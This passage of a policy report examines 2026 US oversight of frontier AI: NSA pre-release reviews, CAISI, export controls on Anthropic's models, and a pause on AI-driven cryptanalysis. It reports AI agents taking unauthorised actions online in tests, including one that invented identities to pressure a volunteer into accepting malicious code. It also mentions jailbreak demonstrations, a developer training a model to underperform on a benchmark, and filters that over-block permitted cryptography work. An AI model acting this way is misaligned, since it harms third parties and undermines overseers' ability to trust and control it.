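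Trump also specified that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to that section, and agencies keep their powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to require export licences. The order also gives companies no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on it to sue if a review overran.

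### The civilian testing centre

The United States already had a civilian body that tested AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that once approved the NSA's suspect random number generator. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* lists CAISI's duties as managing voluntary testing agreements with developers, evaluating foreign models and, in theory, coordinating other agencies' work on AI risks. No statute sets out these duties, so a president can easily take them away.

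CAISI was expanding in the spring of 2026. In April, CAISI and the NSA were among the few government bodies with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while CISA had none, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). In May, the Commerce Department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. But the spy agencies and the Commerce Department were arguing over who should do the testing, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

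The order largely settled that argument in the NSA's favour. It does not name CAISI. Officials had to consult CAISI's parent institute when they designed the benchmark, but the order does not list the Commerce Department among those the NSA's director must consult about what counts as a covered model. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

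In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep working and publishing. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two bodies to work together. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had publicly shown the weaknesses of Chinese models compared with American ones. A civilian tester can therefore serve the advantage task too. Moving the tests to the Commerce Department would remove the conflict of interest that comes from also breaking into foreign computers, but other conflicts would remain because the department exists partly to promote American business.

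CISA, the only purely defensive agency of the three in charge of the benchmark, was poorly equipped to act as a counterweight to the other two. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute at New York University, wrote that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed cutting another $700 million from its budget.

### How far the framework had got by December

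The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so many observers expected to read the framework. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to ...", an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

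Officials went through the framework with selected companies on 4 August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together what it contains from people familiar with the meeting and from other press reports:

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, but it does not clearly define either condition.
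- Developers should submit a model when it is close to launch, and a mix of officials from several agencies will review it.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and even the developer's own staff have limited use of it.

The limit on the developer's staff may be the most protective of these rules, because a company can do harm with a model before releasing it, and most oversight plans ignore that period.

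The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and modify. On the day companies learned this, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's first choice. He said regulation would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Cairncross is right that the technology moves faster than rule-making. But testing before release matters more for open models, because nobody can recall one after thousands of people have copied it, while a developer can withdraw a closed model if something goes wrong. Chinese developers publish many of the best open models and would probably not volunteer for an NSA review, but American developers might.

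Three weeks later, the NSA's Tim Kosiba spoke of wanting access to all the models. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers, or testing classified networks with it. Kosiba did not name any company or say whether one had handed over an unreleased model, and his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully working.

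The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month the government reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group that had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in the autumn that Cairncross's office had still declined to produce the key documents. By December the largest companies had agreed to the framework, but outsiders had no official account of which models the government had examined or what it had found.

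### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump promised that his order would not create a licence, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence without changing the rules for anybody else. Anthropic had just launched Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards against hacking, and Mythos 5, a version for selected users. The licence requirement applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them "unprecedented".

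Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including American ones, to be sure of complying. Fable 5 had been available for three days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Anthropic and the administration gave very different reasons for the directive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no details, but that it understood somebody had shown the government a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic said that in the demonstration it reviewed, Fable 5 had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaks and Anthropic had not taken them seriously.

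Neither account can be checked without the technical evidence. But an export control was a strange remedy for a jailbreak, since American criminals could use the jailbreak too. Testing before the launch had not prevented the dispute, although Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, allowing Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations and reserving the right to change that list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. In a letter seen by Reuters and described by DW, he said he did so because of commitments by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* adds that Anthropic promised government partners pre-release access to models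 that advance abilities in security-sensitive areas.

The June order had made early access optional. Anthropic may well have been willing to give it anyway, since it had already let the government test Fable 5. But other developers could see that the company made its promise just after the government had taken its best products off the market. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

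The NSA does not seem to have used this episode to its advantage. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else, according to Defense One, and the classified benchmark was not due until August.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The dispute with the Pentagon was about how the government could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work.

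Anthropic sued, with mixed results. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation, two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November.

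Meanwhile the NSA, part of the same department, had obtained exceptions and was trying out Mythos. An official who considers a supplier too risky for the armed forces would not normally let the department's most secretive agency use its product. The NSA may simply have known how to contain the risk. The exceptions also suggest that the government wanted Anthropic's technology more than it feared it.

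The designation is formally separate from the testing framework, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing will remember what happened to a company that refused the government's terms.

### Reports of secret scrutiny

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on 6 December, reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. VandeHei likened this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name the models or explain how an official can reject one when the law requires no approval. Some may be the models from the June dispute.

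The NSA answered two days later in a statement published by Lotz (2026) in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. The agency said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was working with the companies because foreign intelligence services were targeting their models, research and staff. This doesn't quite contradict VandeHei, since an agency can hold back one model for a month without slowing technology as a whole. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography.

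VandeHei's account is plausible. OpenAI had complained in June that government reviews of its own model were not sustainable, which suggests that the reviews were more than a formality. But a single article with unnamed sources can't establish how often the NSA slows a model, or whether it requests or requires the delay. VandeHei approved of the practice, calling it "smart, proactive thinking". If a model could break the encryption that banks use, a quiet request to wait would protect people, and announcing the reason might help attackers.

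A developer can therefore legally refuse a review, but it is much less free to do so in practice, because a minister can stop its sales to foreigners with one letter and it may want defence contracts. A small firm with no government business and no model near the frontier is probably as free to refuse as the order says. The few companies that matter most for catastrophic misuse are the least free, which may be good for safety. But the pressure on them follows no published rule, so officials can apply it for good or bad reasons.

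### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the AI task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, on 4 October. It is called the Super Intelligence Force because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". A week before the announcement, he had hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

In the post quoted in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump said the task force would make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protect the interests of all Americans. Its members also include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations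 and AI companies, among others.

A single sentence thus gives Clayton both mandates, with leadership first. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" helped Clayton get the job, because he oversees the agency. That is a reporter's inference, but it makes sense. If the NSA concluded that the best American model was too dangerous to release, its warning would go to an official whose other task is to keep American models ahead. He could weigh both considerations with access to all the secret evidence, which few other officials could do. He could also suppress the warning without the public knowing it existed.

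Clayton's first notable public statement on the subject treated the two tasks as one. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in December that they had found weaknesses in some encryption, he called cooperation between companies and government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". Three days later, the NSA similarly promised that American technology could "be developed at full speed with confidence". An examiner that may one day have to tell a company to stop would do better not to make that promise.

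### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain assigned the testing of new AI models to a civilian body, the AI Security Institute, which was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute works with the security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, so its testers can learn from secret intelligence about attackers. The department does not break into foreign computers, as intelligence agencies do, but it wants AI companies to invest in Britain. This gives it a milder conflict of interest, similar to the US Commerce Department's.

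The institute has tested some of the same models as the NSA, and it publishes its results, including some that embarrass itself and others. In August it disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, about 8 per cent. Nextgov/FCW described the worst case, in which an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Nolan reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions the institute catalogued, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

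The testers shared the blame, because they had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. An intelligence agency could make the same mistake, with worse consequences. If a model on the NSA's computers attacked a real company abroad during a test, the victim might reasonably take the attack for American espionage. The agency would probably classify the incident, which would keep other testers from learning from it.

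Britain's arrangement has a weakness that putting a different ministry in charge would not fix. The leading models are American, so the British testers need US permission as well as the companies' goodwill. The June export controls applied to every foreign national, which appeared to include the institute's staff. When the White House briefed companies in August, it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

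### The case for an intelligence examiner

The main argument for the NSA is its skill. It employs some of the world's best hackers, which helps it judge whether a model is dangerously good at hacking. Jim Himes, the Democratic congressman, described the agency in Defense One (2026) as the place "where our real computational brains are". VandeHei goes further and calls it the only federal agency able to attack top models in tests and to handle an unexpected crisis in encryption.

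"Only" is probably too strong. CAISI was testing frontier models before the order, and the British institute, which also tests them, is part of a science ministry. But both are small and new, and neither has decades of experience breaking into well-defended networks. The NSA's advantage is likely to be greatest with the most capable models, because a less skilled tester might miss some of what such a model can do and declare it safe.

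The agency also has information that civilians lack. It knows which flaws foreign hackers are exploiting and which networks they have entered, so it can test whether a model would have given a real attacker something new. It can also watch for foreign spies trying to steal the model during the review.

There is a decent argument for keeping the benchmark's questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold, and a detailed list of what makes a model dangerous would be useful to criminals. But this does not justify hiding what kinds of ability the test covers, how many models have passed, or who the trusted partners are.

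### The case against

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects to the secret benchmark and to the NSA director's final say. Secrecy is a practical problem as well as a democratic one. Outside researchers cannot repeat a classified test, so an error may survive for years, as the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons did until inspectors could look. Nor does a secret result help a hospital decide whether to trust a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group quoted by Nolan, called the framework a rulebook for protecting the public and added, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

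The conflict of interest is more specific to intelligence agencies. For up to 30 days, the NSA may have a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, while the makers and users of that software do not. The order makes access subject to requirements on "use", but the framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether those requirements forbid the NSA to use the model for spying.

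The NSA gives up little by reporting a flaw that a new model finds, because others will soon have the same model and the flaw will quickly lose its value. But this also means the agency gains if the public release comes later, or if it gets a version that nobody else has. That could make it too strict an examiner, while its hurry as a customer to get the model could make it too lenient. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was being too strict or too lenient.

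Flaws that a model finds during a review should in principle go through the equities process. But that process has an exemption for agreements that forbid disclosure, which might apply because the June order requires nondisclosure terms. Those terms may protect only the developer's secrets. If they also cover what the model finds, the flaws could bypass the process.

Smaller developers worry most about favouritism. Three companies commented on the draft framework, and by Nolan's account only a handful were present when officials explained it. A developer outside that group does not know whether the framework would cover its model. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that such companies would have to decide whether to opt in without seeing the terms. If customers treat a reviewed model as "government-approved", a developer with an equally safe but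 unreviewed model will lose sales. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market research group, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Developers of open models are divided, because escaping the review saves them trouble but may also leave them without the approval.

The choice of trusted partners could matter even more. A security company that gets a new model a month before its competitors can repair its own products first and use that to sell its services. Under the order, the purpose is to protect critical infrastructure, but there are no public criteria for who qualifies. The government treated Anthropic, one of the three companies closest to the framework, more harshly than any outsider, which makes it hard to believe that officials simply favour insiders. The case fits better with officials who reward and punish companies case by case. A smaller company has little hope of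 influencing such officials, and it cannot appeal to criteria that are not public.

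## Restricting research: cryptography from the 1970s to 2026

In 2026 the NSA reportedly asked three AI companies to stop a line of research because the results might help someone break the encryption that protects bank accounts and private messages. The request came much earlier than model reviews, which take place close to launch. The NSA also breaks encryption itself, which gave it a second possible reason to ask. American officials had tried to limit cryptographic research and its uses several times since the 1970s, and those attempts give some idea of what such limits can achieve.

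### Secrecy orders and a warning letter

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies keep an invention secret even if the government did not fund any of the work. When an agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor not to disclose the invention. The order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. An inventor who discloses the invention can lose the patent rights and go to prison for up to two years.

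This caused little trouble while governments did nearly all serious cryptography. But in 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later, three researchers at MIT invented the RSA cipher, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only one person can read. Internet shopping came to depend on these methods. Mathematicians at GCHQ had found essentially the same ones by 1974, but they were kept secret until 1997. If the American work had also been kept secret, the public might have waited much longer for secure online payments.

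In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, whose members were about to discuss this work at a conference. He warned that sharing it with foreigners without a licence could break arms export rules. He did not mention his employer, and the NSA said he had acted on his own. The researchers consulted lawyers. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for a while, and Hellman presented his students' work himself because Stanford's lawyer doubted that the university could protect the students. The government prosecuted nobody. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the president's science adviser that using the export rules against published research was unconstitutional.

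Secrecy orders were little more effective once the inventors complained in public. In April 1978 the Patent Office imposed them on George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin who had designed a cipher device, and on a group in Seattle that had built a cheap voice scrambler. It lifted Davida's order within about two months and the Seattle group's that autumn. In 1987 it ordered three Israeli scientists to keep secret a method of proving identity that they had already described at conferences, then cancelled that order too.

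The Act is still in force, with more than 5,000 orders in effect across all technologies. Many of the inventors are government contractors and few object, which is probably why the Act survives. But it has little effect on mathematics, which researchers usually publish without applying for a patent.

### Asking instead of ordering

Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, tried persuasion. At his suggestion, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group. In 1981 the group proposed that cryptographers send their papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even mild restraints would damage research.

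Some authors took part in voluntary review, and the NSA seldom objected to their papers. The review gave the agency early notice of new work with little inconvenience to anyone, but it could not stop a determined person from publishing. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by one of its employees, Ralph Merkle, describing two new ciphers. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. Someone who had reviewed the paper then gave a copy to John Gilmore, an activist, who posted it on the internet. Voluntary review faded as the field grew and more of its researchers worked outside the United States.

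### The Clipper chip and the export controls

By the 1990s the main dispute was over encryption products. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) describes the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. The chip would have encrypted telephone calls, but government agencies would have held the keys to decrypt them. Companies and security researchers objected strongly, and in 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in the design.

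Each Clipper device sent a short block of data that investigators could use to recover the key. The receiving device checked the block with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore try random blocks until the other device accepted a false one, which Blaze estimated would take about 42 minutes. Castro, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, treats this as proof that such safeguards can create weaknesses. The flaw defeated the scheme's purpose by letting criminals keep the chip's strong encryption while shutting out the police, but it did not expose honest callers. Hardly anyone except the government bought the devices, and the administration gave up the scheme.

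The export controls lasted longer and achieved more. The State Department treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. From 1992 officials readily approved products with 40-bit keys. Searching all the 56-bit keys of DES takes 65,536 times as much work. In 1995 a French student used idle computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days. Many American companies sold a weak version of their software abroad, and some customers at home used it too.

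These controls probably let the NSA read more foreign messages for longer, although nobody outside the agency can measure how many. But foreign companies supplied the encryption that American companies could not export. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American manufacturers complained that they were losing sales for no benefit, and the Clinton administration dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000. The controls were still weakening security in 2015, when researchers found that many secure websites accepted the old export-strength keys and that attackers could make browsers use them.

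Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had devised. Officials said he did, even for the paper explaining it. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled the next year that computer source code is speech and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, two to one, but the court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The case ended in 2003 without a final decision, after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against him. In 2000 another appeals court held, in a separate case, that the constitution protects source code as speech.

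Most of these measures restricted ways of protecting information. In 2026 the government was worried about ways of breaking that protection. The case for keeping attacks secret is stronger, because a bank can operate without knowing how to attack its own encryption. But cryptographers need to attack ciphers to find out which ones are sound.

### How the pause of 2026 came about

During the summer of 2026, AI companies told the NSA and CAISI, the government's civilian testing centre, that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reported this on 6 December, naming Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. He wrote that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked the companies to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other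 things, that China might steal the work.

On the same day, Reuters reported that Anthropic had kept such research suspended since October and that Google had nearly stopped its own in November (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). The Information had already reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused work that might lead to breakthroughs, and the *New York Times* had reported three days later that the NSA had asked for the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, credits the same detail to the *Financial Times*.

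Reuters' two sources said that all three companies had paused, but VandeHei thought it unclear whether they all had. The NSA insisted on 8 December that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but DiMolfetta noted that it would not say whether it had asked for a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to confirming the request when he told a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided to control how such work was done and "who sees what when". The request very probably happened, given Altman's remark and the accounts of several newspapers' anonymous sources, but its exact terms are unknown.

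### The public warning

Two sets of findings were confused with each other that week. On 30 November Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography, the newer encryption designed to withstand a future quantum computer. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that outside cryptographers judged this research interesting but no threat to encryption in use. The findings that alarmed the government concerned older encryption, and the companies had disclosed them privately.

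On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Its announcement cited recent discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but did not name the systems (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The agency's timetable for the move already included a 1 January deadline (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Even so, the mathematician Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). VandeHei reported that it came sooner than even the companies had expected.

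In a calmer statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the faster move. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery and also saw no immediate danger.

Readers trying to reconcile "immediately accelerate" with "no immediate threat" often assumed the worst. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and rumours spread that AI was about to solve one of the most famous problems in computer science. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an American official who felt obliged to add that people did not need to hoard food.

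OpenAI and Anthropic tried to restore calm with a joint statement on 5 December. In the version published by Anthropic (2026), the companies wrote that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the mathematics and had always existed, but they did not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely about what to reveal and when. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries.

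The companies also moved up the date for replacing their own encryption from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. That is probably the best public clue to how seriously they take the weaknesses, because the change is expensive and they know what they found. It does not mean that anyone can exploit the weaknesses now. According to Soghoian, Rob Joyce, the former NSA official who once ran the equities process, called the matter a strategic priority, not an emergency.

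NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published one short notice on 3 December. Soghoian complains that the notice named no algorithms and seemed to address only the research Anthropic had published. As he understood it, the experts who knew more had promised to keep quiet. He found that the most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

### The proposed rules

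The NSA wanted lasting controls as well. Reuters' sources said on 6 December that the agency was considering three:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography.
- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding.

The agency had shown the proposals to the companies. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or who would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for private employees who do secret work for it, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. If adopted, the rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s.

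Something close to the second proposal took effect almost at once without any government rule. Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, reported on 8 December that Anthropic had forbidden customers to use Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used encryption. The ban also covers attacks on the post-quantum standards, and applies even to security researchers the company has vetted. Anthropic admitted that its filters might block some permitted work, including the design of new ciphers and research in number theory. It expected the filters to affect fewer than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus model, or about one in 17,000. That figure is a poor measure of the effect on cryptography, because cryptographers are a tiny share of Anthropic's customers and the filters could affect a large part of their work.

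Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, went further the same day and suggested that the government might reserve certain dangerous AI abilities, including breaking encryption, for public institutions and national laboratories. Those institutions would presumably include the NSA.

### What the agency's actions reveal about its motives

An agency that cared only about protection would want everyone, including foreign hospitals and banks, to replace the weak ciphers. It would tell maintainers of encryption software enough to set their priorities and help them test the replacements. Any pause would end on a published date or once the repairs were far enough along. The agency would also stop exploiting the weaknesses itself.

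An intelligence agency that cared only about advantage would quietly replace the encryption on its own country's networks and leave everyone else's alone. It would collect each new discovery before others heard of it, use it on foreign messages it had already recorded, and keep outside researchers from repeating the work. It would benefit from a pause in research for as long as it could find reasons to extend it.

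| What the NSA reportedly did or proposed | Protective reason | Advantage reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asked companies to pause | Leaves less for a thief to steal and gives people time to replace ciphers | Keeps others from finding attacks the agency has or wants |
| Did not name the weak ciphers | Gives attackers no starting point | Foreign targets may keep using them |
| Warned in public | Gets the weak ciphers replaced | Protects American secrets, but alerts foreign targets too |
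| Seeks clearances for researchers | Makes it harder for spies to get in | Brings private scientists under government secrecy rules |
| Seeks limits on AI customers | Keeps a powerful tool from criminals | Slows independent and foreign researchers |
| Seeks a first look at findings | Lets experts judge the danger and arrange repairs | Lets the agency use a weakness before anyone repairs it |

Every act in the table fits both motives to some degree, but the public warning fits protection much better, because an agency seeking advantage would be unlikely to tell its targets to change their ciphers. As an example with invented percentages, suppose an observer thinks the two motives equally likely, and estimates that a protective agency would issue such a warning 90 per cent of the time and an advantage-seeking one 30 per cent. Learning of the warning should raise the observer's confidence in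 the protective motive from 50 to 75 per cent. Learning of the pause should not change that confidence if both kinds of agency would have asked for one. A real agency with both tasks probably has both motives.

The warning would be less impressive if the NSA had known about the weaknesses for years. Soghoian says that whether it had is the central question of the affair, and that only people with access to classified information can answer it. The suspicion is reasonable, because the agency knew of differential cryptanalysis long before outsiders published it. If the agency did know for years, it acted much as it did over EternalBlue, when it told Microsoft about the flaw only after losing control of its own program. If it learned of the weaknesses from the companies, it issued a warning within months, which is fairly quick for a secretive agency.

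### What a delay can and cannot protect

The main argument for delay is that people need time to replace weak ciphers. Cryptographers often use a rule proposed by the mathematician Michele Mosca. They add the time that information must stay secret to the time it takes to replace the encryption. If the total is longer than the time until somebody can break the encryption, some of the information is in danger.

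Suppose a bank needs nine months to replace a cipher that attackers will be able to break in six. Customers who log in during the last three months are at risk. A pause that delays the attackers by three months removes that risk. It doesn't protect a diplomat's message that must stay secret for ten years, because a spy can record the message now and decrypt it in nine months instead of six. The NSA said in its announcement that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. A pause can therefore protect logins, payments and software updates, but only new encryption can protect lasting secrets, and it doesn't cover anything people sent before they installed it.

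The other argument for delay is the risk of theft. A foreign agency that copied a finished attack would not need a frontier model or a team of mathematicians. But a pause does not remove what the companies have already found, and they could have guarded new findings as closely as old ones. The companies say they have restricted access and tightened security. AI companies have guarded their secrets poorly in the past, so officials might doubt that these measures are enough. If they do, stopping the work is a sensible precaution.

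Foreign laboratories will continue in any case. Soghoian told Reuters, in the report carried by Geo News, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. The comparison is rough, because a model's general ability does not determine when its owners will make a particular discovery.

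Limits on research may work slightly better now than they did in the 1990s, when any competent programmer could write a cipher. Very few companies can train a frontier AI model, so a request to three of them can hold back much of the world's most advanced work for a few months. But everyone else who hears of a pause learns where to look. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably building an atomic bomb.

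Clearance rules would shut out many of the people best able to do the work. Reuters reported that some foreign cryptographers at American companies feared the government would classify their own research and forbid them to see it. The Patent Office tried to do much the same to the three Israelis in 1987. Companies would have to seek exemptions or move the research to American staff. Grubbs predicts that some cryptographers will leave for Europe and many foreign students will stay away. Both groups could work or study elsewhere.

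The strongest objection is that restrictions hurt defenders. By October the government knew enough to ask Anthropic for a pause, so at least a month passed before it warned the public. Some delay is normal when researchers report a flaw, and officials may have used the time to prepare advice. But large American companies learned first, and a hospital or a foreign bank still does not know which of its systems to replace first. Castro argues that restrictions would leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Grubbs adds that engineers could use the restricted models to find vulnerable systems and design safer ones.

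The post-quantum standards need testing as well. Governments and companies are telling the whole world to adopt them quickly, although cryptographers have had much less time to attack them than the ciphers they replace. NIST remains confident in them, and the November research gave no practical reason to doubt them, but a broad restriction would stop exactly that kind of research. If the new standards had a serious weakness, outsiders would be less likely to discover it before everyone had switched, and the NSA would hear of it first under the proposed rules. OpenAI and Anthropic make part of this case themselves. They say in their joint statement that a system earns trust through repeated attempts to break it, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries.

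There is a decent case for asking a few companies to pause work on attacks against widely used ciphers for some months while people replace them. The case is much weaker for pausing work on attacks against the new standards, because an early discovery would save people from adopting a flawed standard. It is also much weaker for rules with no end date about who may study encryption at all. Grubbs grants that the safety concerns are legitimate, but thinks the restrictions could give the NSA the control over academic cryptography that it has sought for half a century. There is no public evidence that the agency intends this, but it could happen anyway if the best tools for the work belong to a handful of companies that prefer not to offend the government.

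Researchers would also find these limits harder to challenge than the old ones. Bernstein could sue because officials had told him that he needed a licence, whereas a cryptographer whom Claude refuses to help can object only to a private company's terms of use. American courts forbid officials to coerce a company into suppressing speech, but the cryptographer would have to prove that the NSA had coerced Anthropic, and the agency has not confirmed that it made any request.

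## How oversight of intelligence works and how well

Only someone with access to the NSA's files could say whether the agency pressed Anthropic to restrict cryptographers, or how long it had known about the weak ciphers. Most democracies give a few outsiders such access through oversight bodies, which are the committees, courts, inspectors and boards that examine an agency from outside its chain of command.

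Overseers learn most of what they know from the agency. A judge who approves a wiretap reads an application that the agency wrote, about a suspect whom nobody else has investigated, and cannot check the facts in person as a factory inspector can. In August 2013 Reggie Walton, then presiding judge of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, told the *Washington Post* that the court had to rely on the accuracy of the information the government gave it and did "not have the capacity to investigate issues of noncompliance."

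Agencies have similar trouble with their own staff. Congress's auditor, GAO (2026), found that the FBI relied on employees to report their own breaches of the rules for "assessments", which are preliminary inquiries. The FBI acknowledged that it was probably missing some breaches but had not examined whether other tools could find them.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

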